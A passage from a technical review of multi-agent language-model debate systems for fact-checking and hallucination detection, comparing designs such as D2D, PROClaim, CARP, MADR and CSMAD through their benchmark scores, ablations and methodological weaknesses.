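Han, Zheng and Tang compared D2D with a standard debate that had a single judge and two debaters with generic profiles. Both ran for four rounds, so the debaters had the same number of turns. The test sets were Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media posts, and FakeNewsDataset, which has longer news texts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

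| Method, all with GPT-4o | Weibo21 (4,834 texts) | FakeNewsDataset (932 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| Repeated self-criticism | 76.3 | 73.7 |
| Standard debate | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| D2D without topic profiles | 79.4 | 78.5 |
| D2D without stages | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| D2D judged on factuality only | 78.9 | 76.7 |
| D2D | 82.2 | 81.7 |

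The standard debate was hardly better than a single model that criticised and revised its own answer. D2D beat the standard debate by 5.2 and 6.9 points, differences too large to attribute to chance on sets of this size. None of the comparisons included a vote.

Much of D2D's lead depends on how the judges score the debate. When they judged only factuality, D2D was just 1.9 points ahead of the standard debate on each dataset, even though it kept its profiles and stages. It's unclear why the other dimensions help. Clarity and ethics may be useful signs of fake news, or several separate scores may be steadier than one. The losses from removing each of three parts separately add up to more than D2D's whole lead over the standard debate, so the parts seem to depend on one another.

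Han and colleagues then changed the model at one stage at a time. Changing it at the judgment stage affected the F1 score most. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5-turbo at that stage lowered the score by 6.9 points, while using GPT-4.1 raised it by 3.0.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the order and names of the sides affected D2D's verdicts. The verdict changed for 12 of 200 texts when the "fake" side spoke first, and for nine when the sides were called "Supporter" and "Skeptic". They conclude that D2D is robust to both changes. However, the debaters' wording varies from run to run, so rerunning the debates without either change might have altered a similar number of verdicts.

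Longer debates seemed to work better for longer texts. The best number of rounds was four for texts under 100 words, five for texts of 100 to 300 words and six for those over 300 words. This pattern is tentative because each length group had only 50 texts, so a single verdict changes accuracy by two percentage points.

#### What is D2D detecting?

D2D did equally well on news published after GPT-4o's training data ended. On 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, it scored 83.9%, against 78.7% for the standard debate and 74.5% for a direct answer. GPT-4o could not have memorised these events and had no search tool to look them up, so it must have relied on general knowledge and on how the texts read.

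A comparison in a later paper by the same group supports this. RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained to classify texts as real or fake, scored 79.8% on Weibo21 and 81.2% on FakeNewsDataset. Without debate or evidence, it beat the standard debate on both datasets and came within half a percentage point of D2D on FakeNewsDataset. Unlike D2D, RoBERTa needed labelled examples for training. Still, the result suggests that a model can detect much of the fake news in these datasets from the text alone, so the scores are weaker evidence of D2D's ability to check a disputed figure.

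Han and colleagues also removed 917 posts from Weibo21 before the main experiment. These were the longest texts and those they considered too vague to verify, such as "The stock market is booming again". On the full dataset, D2D's accuracy was 78.8%. A system with a neutral verdict could have kept the vague posts and labelled them undecidable.

### ED2D: what does evidence add to a structured debate?

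In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a search for evidence to D2D and called the result ED2D. ED2D keeps the same sides, profiles and five stages, and retrieves evidence in the free debate and judgment stages. A model picks up to five people, things or concepts from the claim, and the program looks them up in Wikipedia. The model then labels each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. The debaters use the supporting and refuting passages in their arguments, and the judges also receive the neutral ones.

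A new test set, Snopes25, contains 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes investigated between January and June 2025, of which 252 were false and 196 true. The simpler methods also received a comparable retrieval module, so the effect of evidence can be compared with that of structure. Each cell below gives accuracy without evidence, then with it.

| Method, all with GPT-4o | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | Snopes25 |
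|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 67.1 → 74.3 | 66.3 → 73.3 | 60.0 → 69.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.0 → 78.2 | 72.3 → 75.4 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Repeated self-criticism | 76.3 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 75.1 | 65.0 → 69.3 |
| Standard debate | 77.0 → 78.5 | 74.8 → 77.2 | 68.5 → 70.7 |
| D2D → ED2D | 82.2 → 83.6 | 81.7 → 84.5 | 74.1 → 77.9 |

Evidence helped every method on every dataset, and it helped the single direct answer most. It added 1.4, 2.8 and 3.8 points in the structured debate. The 3.8-point gain amounts to 17 more correct verdicts out of 448 and could be partly luck.

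Structure made a larger difference than evidence. On Snopes25 with evidence, the standard debate got only six more claims right than the single direct answer, but ED2D got 32 more right than the standard debate. Even without evidence, D2D did better than the standard debate with evidence.

This looks like the reverse of the Tool-MAD results, where evidence made the larger difference on two datasets. Two differences probably explain most of the contrast. Tool-MAD's tests allowed the verdict "not enough evidence", which a model without documents tends to choose and is often marked wrong for, whereas here the model had to guess between real and fake. ED2D's evidence was also weaker, since a Wikipedia article about a person named in a new rumour may give background without mentioning the rumour.

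Even on Snopes25, whose claims professional fact-checkers chose to investigate, the text classifier RoBERTa scored 75.3%. This was slightly above D2D and only 2.6 points below ED2D, the best debate system.

One published debate shows how a verdict can rest partly on something other than evidence. The claim was that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air. The affirmative side cited Wikipedia's summaries of research on airborne droplets, and the negative side replied that there was little proof of harm. The judges sided with the affirmative, partly because it appealed to the precautionary principle. That principle can justify closing the lid, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. The researchers also tested the debate transcripts on human readers and found that mistaken ones could mislead them.

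### PROClaim: a trial with a growing body of evidence

PROClaim, the system by Chowdhury and colleagues that adds new passages to its pool in every round, is structured like a court case. GPT-5-mini argues for the claim as the plaintiff, and DeepSeek-v3.2 argues against it as the defence. Other models preside, criticise the arguments and testify as experts.

Before the trial, a model splits the claim into premises that can be tested separately, and the program searches a collection of PubMed abstracts on COVID-19 for each one. It also runs one query for supporting evidence and another for opposing evidence, so that a one-sided search does not decide the case in advance. Each passage receives a relevance score *r* and a credibility score *c*, both between 0 and 1, and its weight is

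*w* = *r* × *c*.

The court admits passages with a weight above 0.5, marks those above 0.1 and up to 0.5 as disputed, and discards the rest. A highly relevant passage (0.9) from a mediocre source (0.5) has a weight of 0.45, so the court keeps it but marks it as disputed.

In each round, each side names a gap in the evidence and proposes a search, which the presiding model rewrites before the program runs it. A new passage enters the pool only if it differs enough from those already there, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.8 to the closest one. The sides then present their arguments and may ask for an expert witness. Afterwards, each side criticises its own performance, and what it found missing goes into the next search.

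After the debate, the two sides switch roles and repeat the whole debate. Three judges from different model families, DeepSeek-R1, Hermes-3 and Qwen3, read both transcripts and decide by majority vote. Chowdhury and colleagues chose different models hoping that their errors would differ, and the errors did differ somewhat. DeepSeek-R1 refuted claims too readily, while Hermes-3 often called true claims inconclusive.

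#### Does the courtroom help?

Chowdhury and colleagues tested PROClaim on 120 claims from Check-COVID, each labeled either true or false. It got 98 right (81.7%), compared with 86 (71.7%) for a standard debate with two debaters, one judge and retrieved evidence. The comparison does not isolate the effect of structure, because PROClaim used an average of 67.5 passages per claim and the standard debate used five.

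The version without progressive retrieval still had the courtroom roles, the role switch, the three judges and about 37 passages per claim. It got 89 claims right, only three more than the standard debate, but it was limited to three rounds instead of ten, which may have lowered its score. Removing the role switch reduced the number of correct claims by five, replacing the three judges with one reduced it by four, and removing self-criticism reduced it by one. The second debate, with roles switched, also retrieved more evidence, so its benefit may come from the extra searching.

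Three runs of the full system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, a spread of 16 percentage points that is more than twice the effect of any single component. Chowdhury and colleagues trace part of this variation to chance differences in how a model split the claims into premises, which affected every later step.

When the panel returned "inconclusive", Chowdhury and colleagues scored the verdict as "supported", on the principle that a claim stands until someone refutes it. This follows the presumption of innocence, but it is an odd rule for fact-checking, because an unproven claim may be false. The rule also counts a verdict as correct when the claim is true but the judges could not confirm it.

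A single call to GPT-5-mini with retrieved evidence got 103 claims right, five more than the trial in which the same model played the plaintiff. Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single call leaves no record of how the arguments developed. PROClaim used about 211,000 tokens (word fragments) per claim to produce that record, eleven times as many as the standard debate.

### Dividing the claim into parts

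Some claims are hard to check because they combine several facts. Each claim in the HOVER dataset, for example, needs evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. The designer of a debate can help by setting which parts of a claim the debaters examine and in what order.

#### PGR-Debate: arguing about the plan

*Program-Guided Refinement with Debate* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, undated preprint) describes PGR-Debate, in which the debaters argue about a plan for checking the claim rather than the claim itself. A model first writes the plan as a short program with three kinds of step. A Question step finds a missing fact, a Verify step tests a statement, and the Predict step combines the results into a verdict. For the Nigeria claim, a program might ask what share of Nigerians live in urban areas, verify that the answer is 52%, and predict "supported" if it is. This program is flawed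 because the question does not ask for the current share, so the figure from 2008 would be an acceptable answer.

Two debaters look for such flaws. The first works from a list of known error types with examples, while the second looks, without a list, for anything that could make the explanation unfaithful. Each reads the other's criticism and revises its own until both label the program correct or they reach the round limit. A third model, the Finalizer, then rewrites the program, and another step runs it.

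The main comparison is with ProgramFC, an earlier system that writes several programs of this kind without debate and combines their answers. Xue and colleagues ran both systems with Qwen2.5-32B on HOVER and on FEVEROUS-S, the part of FEVEROUS that needs only text, using gold and retrieved evidence. PGR-Debate had the higher macro-F1 in five of the eight comparisons and the lower in three, with an average lead of 0.2 points. It scored lower on the four-article claims with both gold and retrieved evidence, although a better plan should help most on those claims.

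The debate was more useful for repairing broken programs. With a smaller model that Xue and colleagues trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, ProgramFC returned an error instead of a verdict on 66% of HOVER claims, while PGR-Debate did so on 2.9%. The rewriting step seems important, since removing the Finalizer in a test with Qwen2.5-32B raised the error rate from 2.6% to 15.6%.

Xue and colleagues also report a gain of 42 to 43 points in the faithfulness of individual steps, but that figure compares PGR-Debate and ProgramFC running on different models. When both systems used Qwen2.5-14B, PGR-Debate was more faithful than ProgramFC on individual steps (48.7% versus 18.2%) but less faithful on whole programs (6.6% versus 19.1%), so it is hard to call it a clear improvement.

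#### CARP: linked sub-claims and opposing teams

Lo, Shalin and colleagues (2026) combined planning with debate in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*. Their system, CARP, splits a claim into sub-claims and draws a graph of the people and things they share. One example is the claim that the star of *Respiro* appeared in a film with Tom Cruise and that Bonnie Hunt was also in it. A careless split produces the sub-claim "Bonnie Hunt costarred in the same movie", which nobody can check without knowing which film it means. The graph links the two mentions of the film, and CARP rewrites the sub-claim to name the other actors.

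A planner then decides which sub-claims have to come first and what kind of evidence each one needs. The search builds chains of documents, adding what it has already found to the next query. If *d*₁, *d*₂, … are the distances in meaning between each query and the document it returned, the score of a chain of *h* documents is

−(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₕ),

so chains of close matches score highest. The program keeps the best three and stops after four documents.

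A support team and a refutation team examine the sub-claims according to the plan. Each team can mix models from different companies. After reading the opposing case, a debater may change its stance if it explains why. A judge gives the verdict, and the claim counts as supported only if every sub-claim is. CARP treats a claim without conclusive support as refuted, whereas PROClaim treats it as supported. If the Nigeria debate ended with two unreconciled figures, the two systems would record opposite verdicts from the same arguments.

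With retrieved evidence, CARP running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had the highest macro-F1 in every category: 74.9 on HOVER's two-article claims, 66.5 on three, 65.4 on four and 73.2 on FEVEROUS-S. It led PACAR, the strongest earlier system in most of these categories, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. PACAR used the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, so CARP's better models could account for that lead.

The ablations are more informative. Lo and colleagues ran them with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B:

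| Part removed | HOVER, 2 articles | HOVER, 4 articles | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing teams | −2.2 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Chained search | −2.1 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| Graph of sub-claims | −2.7 | −5.2 | −5.0 |

The opposing teams helped, but on the hardest claims, dividing the claim clearly and searching better helped nearly twice as much. Lo and colleagues say the teams help more as claims become more complex. The evidence for this is weak, because removing the teams lowered the score on three-article claims by only 1.5 points, less than on two-article claims. All the scores come from single runs.

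With retrieved evidence, debates that mixed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than debates with GPT-4o alone, but used about 46 model calls instead of 29 for a three-article claim. Without evidence, the mixture scored three to four points lower than GPT-4o alone. When the two models recalled different information and had no document to check it against, the judge tended to refute the claim. Mixing models may therefore help mainly when the debaters have retrieved evidence.

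### Should debaters have to take sides?

D2D, PROClaim, and He and colleagues' DebateCV assign each debater a side. In MADKE and Tool-MAD, debaters can reach any verdict.

Assigned sides are meant to make someone look for evidence that a first impression would leave out. They also protect a debate from conformity, which can depend on who speaks last. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed one misinformed debater in a debate without assigned sides and varied its turn. The other debaters adopted its answer in 0 to 17% of cases when it spoke first, 8 to 33% when second and 24 to 62% when last. A debater with a fixed side cannot give in like this, although a judge might still favour the last speaker.

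Assigning a debater a side removes the information its own verdict would provide. If two debaters have different evidence and choose their own verdicts, their agreement is some reason to believe them. If one has to say "true" and the other "false", the outcome depends on the judge, which may be why the choice of judge mattered so much in D2D. One side also has to defend a falsehood. In PROClaim, the plaintiff conceded 0.03 times per 1,000 words and the defence 0.01 times. Chowdhury and colleagues count this as a strength, because the debaters did not give way to please each other. But every claim in the test was either true or false, so one side was always wrong and should often have had something to concede.

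Few experiments compare the two approaches directly, and their results conflict. With GPT-3.5 on FEVER without evidence, Liang's debate, which forces disagreement, did worse than Du's free debate. In later tests by Jeong and colleagues, Liang's debate did better than a single answer with GPT-4o-mini but much worse than a single answer with Llama-3.3-70B. The effect of forced disagreement evidently varies with the model. D2D did much better than a standard debate, but it changed the profiles, stages and judges as well as the sides, so its lead can't be attributed to the sides alone.

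Several designs assign sides but give debaters some flexibility. CARP's debaters start with a side but may abandon it. To check a model's response for errors, *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend. But its prompt also asks them to adopt valid points from the other side and tells them that the judge values this.

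A system can also assign each debater a way of reading the evidence instead of a conclusion. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) uses three copies of GPT-5.5 to check claims against supplied evidence. The sceptic looks for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepts paraphrase and direct inference as support, and the domain expert checks that the evidence covers every name, quantity and relation. Each can reach either verdict and revise it after reading what the others wrote. Fixed rules then combine the verdicts, giving the sceptic a veto unless a majority finds the claim well supported.

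The Tribunal procedure in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses only one advocate, which may argue for or against the claim but must quote the source text for every assertion. A second model, the auditor, decides what each quotation establishes and is not told which side the advocate used it to support.

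## Does tying each argument to a source reduce hallucination?

A debater that has to quote a source for every assertion should find it harder to invent facts. Researchers often describe such rules, and debate in general, as reducing hallucination, but they use the phrase for three different results:

- the system gives fewer wrong verdicts;
- the justification for a verdict contains fewer statements that the evidence does not support;
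- the system gets better at finding false statements in a text that another model wrote.

A faithful justification can still lead to the wrong verdict, as in the Nigeria case, and a debater can reach the right verdict with an invented statistic. The main experiments on MADKE, D2D and PROClaim measure how often verdicts are correct. Jeong and colleagues present Tool-MAD's faithfulness score as a way to detect hallucinations, but the gains they report for the system are also in correct verdicts.

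Finding false statements in another model's text is a form of claim verification, since a program splits the text into single claims and gives each one a verdict. The claims differ from those in other verification tasks, though, because most sentences in a chatbot's answer are true. In the original BingCheck data, only 42 of 3,623 claims were false. Accuracy would be a poor measure on such a set, so studies of detection often report precision and recall for the false statements separately.

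### MADR: a debate about the justification

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, studied only how models explain verdicts. Their system, MADR, receives the correct verdict along with the claim and the evidence, so the study can't show whether debate prevents wrong verdicts.

Kim and colleagues first listed nine types of error. Six are intrinsic and extrinsic versions of errors in a name or figure, an event, or a descriptive phrase. An intrinsic error distorts something in the evidence, and an extrinsic error adds something the evidence doesn't contain. In one claim they studied, a Facebook post falsely attributed a list of political jokes to the comedian Jeff Foxworthy. Fact-checkers traced the list to a blogger called Fritz Edmunds. An explanation crediting "Fritz Foxworthy" would contain an intrinsic error, and one crediting Elon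 Musk an extrinsic error. The other three types are faulty reasoning, overgeneralisation and irrelevant evidence.

The procedure has five steps:

1. A model writes an explanation of the verdict.
2. Two debaters separately list the errors they find, quote the sentences concerned and propose corrections.
3. Each debater reads the other's list, removes mistakes from its own and adds errors it had missed.
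4. A judge decides whether the two lists agree. If they don't, the debaters repeat the third step, up to a fixed limit.
5. Another model, the refiner, receives both lists and revises the explanation without making any other changes.

According to the paper, one debater works from the list of error types and the other looks for problems without it, so that each can catch what the other misses. However, both debaters receive the list in the published prompts, which may make them more alike than intended. The judge checks only for agreement, so if both debaters object to a correct sentence, the refiner will change it.

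In the paper's own example, the explanation stated that there was no credible evidence that Foxworthy wrote the list. One debater called this too definitive, and the refiner added "as of now". The other debater objected to the sentence saying that the claim "suggests" Foxworthy wrote the list, although that sentence was accurate, and the refiner changed the wording to "falsely suggests". Neither edit removed an invented fact. A single model that criticised its own explanation made an edit almost identical to the second one.

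#### How much more faithful were the explanations?

Trained annotators checked 20 explanations from each method, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The claims came from PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that require several pieces of evidence.

| Method | Explanations without errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct explanation | 4 of 20 | 25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 of 20 | 42 |
| Repeated self-criticism | 4 of 20 | 32 |
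| MADR | 6 of 20 | 17 |

MADR produced only two more error-free explanations than the direct method, which could easily be chance. The drop from 25 errors to 17 is more encouraging, although a few bad explanations could account for much of it in such a small sample. Even with MADR, 14 of the 20 explanations contained at least one error.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo rate the explanations for all 445 test claims from 1 to 5, either sentence by sentence or as a whole, and with or without the list of error types. MADR had the highest average in two of these four setups. Every method averaged between 4.70 and 4.99, so the ratings barely distinguished them. The ratings were also far too generous, since direct explanations averaged at least 4.70 even though annotators had found errors in 16 of 20.

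Kendall's tau between the model's ratings and the human ones was at most 0.15, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. Without the list of error types, it was 0.008 for whole explanations. Newer models may be better at this, but the result is a reason for caution about any study that uses only a language model to measure faithfulness.

All three alternatives to MADR used a single model, and the study doesn't compare MADR with an unguided debate about the same explanation. It therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the error types from the benefit of a second reader.

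### Checking quotations by code

A program can check whether a source contains certain words without relying on a model's judgment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued about a story that the judge could not read. They marked their quotations with tags, and a program searched the story for each quotation word for word, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. In later rounds, each quotation appeared with a label showing whether it had passed. Ignoring punctuation keeps a missing comma from invalidating a real quotation, but it is risky for fact-checking because "3.5%" and "35%" become the same if the program treats a decimal point as punctuation.

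GAVEL, a system by Xu, Li and Sheng (2026), applies such a check to fact-checking. As *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes it, debaters must attach explicit evidence to each part of a claim. Code then checks the identifiers of the passages they cite and the words they quote. A judge selects the evidence that counts and gives the verdict. A single model fills all the roles. Xu, Li and Sheng acknowledge that their check shows only that a quotation is present, not that it means what the debater claims.

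#### A justification with five statements

Suppose that debaters on the Nigeria claim have two passages, both invented for this example. Passage A reads: "In 2008, 36% of Nigerians lived in urban areas." Passage B comes from a recent report and reads: "Nigeria's urban share has risen to 52%, although in the north it is still below 45%." One debater argues that the claim is false:

| Statement | Quotation | Do the words appear? | Does the passage support the statement? |
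|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In 2008, 36% of Nigerians lived in urban areas. | A: "36% of Nigerians lived in urban areas" | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The share has risen since then. | B: "Nigeria's urban share has risen" | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Nigeria's urban share is still below 45%. | B: "it is still below 45%" | Yes | No, the figure is for the north |
| 4. The national statistics office has confirmed this. | B: "confirmed by the national statistics office" | No | No |
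| 5. The claim's figure of 52% is therefore too high. | B: "it is still below 45%" | Yes | No |

The code rejects statement 4, because passage B doesn't contain the quoted words. It accepts statement 3, whose quotation is genuine but omits the words "in the north". Statement 5 depends on the same misreading and also passes. Removing statement 4 raises faithfulness from 40% (the passages support two of five statements) to 50% (two of four). The justification now contains less hallucination, but it still leads to the wrong verdict.

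In MADR's terms, statement 3 is an overgeneralisation and statement 4 is an extrinsic error. Word matching is good at catching additions, but it can't catch a distortion that uses the source's own words.

#### How often does a genuine match mislead?

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) gives an idea of the scale of the problem, although it involves no debate. It checks whether numbers in papers written by AI research agents come from the results that the papers name. In a final sample of 60 claims, a simple search for a matching value accepted 87% of the numbers that had the wrong source or none. In an earlier sample, it accepted 95%. Numbers such as 36 or 52 occur in many places, so finding one somewhere in the material is weak evidence that it came from the named result.

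A stricter check, which scored how well the number's origin matched the paper's description of it, was much more reliable and was right about 95% of the time when it certified a number. But it certified only 34% of the numbers that did come from the named result. A debate that used this check would lose most of its good arguments along with the bad ones, and the judge would often have too few arguments left to reach a verdict.

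Another approach is to have a model read each quotation in its context. The Tribunal's auditor does this and is instructed to disregard a quotation about a different population or period, which should exclude statement 3. Even so, only 77% to 81% of the Tribunal's supported, refuted and conflicting verdicts were correct. The wrong ones also rested on quotations that had passed both the code and the auditor.

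Other systems limit this kind of audit to statements that need it. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a program fetches the cited material itself, but a mechanical check verifies a statement only if it tested exactly that claim. It could verify statement 1 but not statement 5, which is a conclusion.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes an audit for claims about what somebody said. If a claim contains a phrase such as "announced" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said what, and when. If they don't, the program changes the verdict to "not enough evidence". This would help with a source that reads "the minister denied that the share is 52%", because a debater could quote only "the share is 52%". The audit wouldn't run on the Nigeria claim, though, because that claim isn't about what somebody said.

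### Restricting what debaters may cite

*LabourCrew* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a source rule inside a debate. Its advocates argue about labour law. In one version they may use only the documents on a shared list, called the evidence ledger, and in the other they can search freely. The restriction greatly reduced the number of unsupported claims but raised faithfulness only moderately.

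The paper attributes the gap to the unrestricted advocates mostly citing relevant texts they had found, rather than inventing claims. Those texts weren't on the ledger, so the system could not check them and counted the claims as unsupported. Part of the reduction therefore comes from how the study defines "unsupported", and the moderate rise in faithfulness is a better guide to how much less the advocates misstated their sources. The restriction still helps readers trace each argument to a document that both sides had.

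A rule that debaters must cite sources also doesn't apply to the summary that a model writes afterwards, which may report an agreement that never occurred. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) adds a separate step that tests whether the collected material implies the summary's statements. The system releases the summary only if it scores at least 0.95. After a limited number of failed revisions, it publishes a report of the disagreement instead.

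The collected material includes the debate transcript and the debaters' private notes as well as retrieved documents. A debater's false figure could therefore count as support for the same figure in the summary, unless another step filters it out. The check is suited to testing whether the debaters really agreed, but a fact-checker would need to exclude the debaters' own words from the evidence.

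### Finding false statements in another model's text

Debate can also be used to check an answer a chatbot has already written. The debaters in the following systems usually have evidence, but no code checks their quotations. The reported gains therefore come from how the debate is organised.

#### A debate that changes with the last verdict

In *Towards Detecting LLMs Hallucination via Markov Chain-based Multi-agent Debate Framework*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) use ChatGPT to split an answer into claims, write two search queries for each and collect ten short pieces of evidence. One copy of the model gives a first verdict, and three others then discuss it, with the most recent verdict determining who speaks first. The Trust debater tends to accept the view it has just read, the Skeptic looks for conflicts between that view and the evidence, and the Leader weighs both and decides.

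If the last verdict was "true", the Skeptic opens the next round. If it was "false", the Trust debater opens by defending that verdict, and the Skeptic then challenges it. With *R* for the last verdict, Sun and colleagues write this as

Pr(Skeptic first | *R* = true) = 1 and Pr(Trust first | *R* = false) = 1.

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. The probabilities here are all 1, so the formula amounts to an if-then rule. The debate ends when all three debaters give the same verdict, after at least two rounds in the main experiments.

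The main comparison is with FacTool, an existing system that extracts claims and retrieves evidence in the same way but has a single model check each claim. On FacTool's data, the debate classified 77.7% of claims correctly, compared with 74.3% for FacTool and 75.5% for a model that checked its own answer. If the set contained 233 claims, as the figures imply, these scores correspond to 181, 173 and 176 correct verdicts. On HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated and accurate text, the debate was right on 255 of 350 examples and FacTool on 245. The debate led on each of HaluEval's three tasks, but by only two to five examples.

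Sun and colleagues point out that repeated questioning also leads the debaters to reject accurate statements. On the dialogue task, the debate correctly identified 62.9% of the accurate responses, while FacTool identified 70.0%.

None of the competing methods was a debate. The nearest thing to a comparison with a simpler debate was a test of speaking order on 80 questions. The method got 56 right with its chosen rule and 55 when the Trust debater always opened. The flexible order that gives the method its name may therefore contribute very little.

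#### MAD-Fact: long answers and the weight of each claim

In MAD-Fact, a model called the clerk splits a long answer into claims, leaving out opinions and advice, and three debaters then check each claim. With GPT-4o, the debaters scored about the same as the single-model system SAFE on false claims and slightly higher on true ones. Ning and colleagues conclude that debate works better when search is optional or required, but is less effective under the adaptive rule.

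The smaller GPT-4o-mini benefited more from the debate. With that model, the debate's average F1 score for false claims across the five datasets was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for SAFE and 0.63 for FIRE, another single-model system, which searches only when the model's confidence is low. Moving to GPT-4o raised SAFE's score by about four points, while the debate under the same rule stayed at 0.68. Discussion may have made up for some of the smaller model's weaknesses, and the larger model had fewer of them. The study did not include an unguided debate.

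Ning and colleagues also wanted the score for a whole answer to reflect which facts were wrong. One of their examples asks for China's largest ethnic minority. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but gives an outdated population figure, and another wrongly names the Han. Each consists of four claims with one error, so each would normally score 75%. Their weighted precision is

*P* = (total weight of the true claims) / (total weight of all claims).

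If the claim that names the group has a weight of 3 and the others each have a weight of 1, the first answer scores 5/6 (83%) and the second scores 3/6 (50%).

To set the weights, several strong models each write a reference answer, and a claim gets more weight if more of the answers contain it. This works well for a central claim that is true, but a false one, such as the statement about the Han, will seldom appear in any reference answer, so its importance is harder to determine this way. Scores based on the weights had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgments. The scores apply only to the finished answer, so they can't make the debaters better at finding errors.

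#### CSMAD: the claim against its contradiction

*CSMAD* (Gupta, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives each debater a different statement to examine. A model first writes two contradictions of the claim, a plain negation and a freely worded alternative. For "chairs with cotton seats are durable", the alternative might be that they wear out quickly. A small separate classifier tests whether the alternative contradicts the claim, and the program uses the negation if it doesn't.

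One debater then judges the claim, and the other judges the contradiction. Neither has to defend its statement. If one answers "true" and the other "false", their verdicts are consistent and they don't need to debate. If they both accept or both reject their statements, each reads the other's reasons and reconsiders, for at most two rounds. A judge can use both debaters' reasoning to decide on the original claim.

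Gupta and colleagues used BoolQ, whose yes/no questions they rewrote as statements, and SciFact, a set of scientific claims with research abstracts as evidence. The table gives macro-F1. The unguided debate is Du's protocol, and the debate with assigned sides is Liang's. In CFMAD, debaters also defend preset answers.

| Method | BoolQ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | SciFact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciFact, Qwen3-8B |
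|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated self-criticism | 75.2 | 63.2 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| One model contrasting its own answers | 79.4 | 68.0 | 73.1 | 57.2 |
| Unguided debate | 80.5 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 59.4 |
| Debate with assigned sides | 78.9 | 66.3 | 73.8 | 58.8 |
| CFMAD | 82.3 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| CSMAD | 84.3 | 75.2 | 77.6 | 64.7 |

The CSMAD study is the only one of the three detection studies that includes an unguided debate, and its results show that comparing a debate only with a single model can be misleading. CSMAD beats repeated self-criticism by an average of 10.3 points, but unguided debate accounts for 5.8 of them. If the study had left out the other debates, readers would probably have credited all 10.3 points to the contradictions. The gains of MADR, the Markov-chain debate and MAD-Fact over single models may be inflated in the same way. Unguided debate was only 1.6 points better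 on average than one model contrasting its own answers.

CSMAD's remaining lead of 4.5 points over unguided debate is consistent across both models and both datasets, although the paper reports no margins of error. A larger test used 5,481 statements about products, of which 1,264 were false. Compared with repeated self-criticism, CSMAD raised recall by 12.7% and unguided debate raised it by 6.3%. The debaters had no reference documents in this test and relied on memory. The best evidence that guided debate detects more hallucinations than unguided debate therefore comes from a system that does not require each argument to be tied to a source, and some of that evidence comes from a test that provided no sources.

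The wording of the contradiction made a considerable difference. On BoolQ with Claude, CSMAD scored 79.2 with plain negations alone, slightly below unguided debate. It scored 82.5 with freely worded contradictions and no classifier, and 84.3 with the full system. In a manual check of 300 claims, 78% of the freely worded contradictions were sound, but the figure was only 63% for claims with precise numbers. With the classifier and the negation as a fallback, 95.6% of the selected contradictions were sound.

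Numerical claims cause a further difficulty because a claim and its opposing statement can both be false. A natural contradiction of the Nigeria claim is that 36% of the current population lives in urban areas. The two statements can't both be true, but both would be false if the real share were 45%. Two debaters who correctly rejected their statements would then have to start a debate as if one of them had made a mistake. A plain negation of the claim avoids this because one of the two must be true, but it gives the second debater no other figure to look for.

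## Is the judge of a debate biased, and can training correct it?

In most designs, a judge separate from the debaters gives the verdict. A judge is biased if something other than the evidence, such as who spoke first or how confident a debater sounded, consistently pushes its verdicts in one direction. Han and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more at D2D's judgment stage than at any other, so a biased judge can give a wrong verdict even after a good debate. He and colleagues found one such bias in DebateCV's judge and tried to remove it through training.

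### How DebateCV works

DebateCV uses two debaters and a judge. All three receive the claim and the same evidence, and the debate runs as follows:

1. The affirmative debater has to defend the claim. It breaks the claim into parts and cites each piece of evidence with its web address.
2. The negative debater has to refute the claim, either with counter-evidence or by arguing that its opponent's evidence is insufficient.
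3. The judge summarises what the round added, notes gaps in each side's case and decides whether to continue. If the debaters are only repeating themselves, it stops the debate and gives one of the four AVeriTeC verdicts with a justification.
4. If the debate is still open after three rounds, the judge has to give a verdict.

One example in the paper is the claim that Amy Coney Barrett "was confirmed as US Supreme Court Justice on Oct. 26, 2020". Some of the evidence mentions 27 October, the day she took up her duties, and a single model called the evidence conflicting. In the debate, the affirmative side cited the 52–48 vote on the 26th, while the negative side argued that "confirmed" could mean taking office. Their disagreement made the ambiguity explicit, and the judge correctly ruled that the claim was about the vote.

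Debate roughly doubled the rate at which the untrained judge gave unjustified neutral verdicts. In the July 2025 version of the paper, the judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the debaters ran on GPT-4o-mini. After a debate, the judge answered "conflicting evidence" for 26.2% of the claims that deserved another verdict, and "not enough evidence" for 9.4%. When it read the evidence without a debate, the rates were 12.6% and 4.5%.

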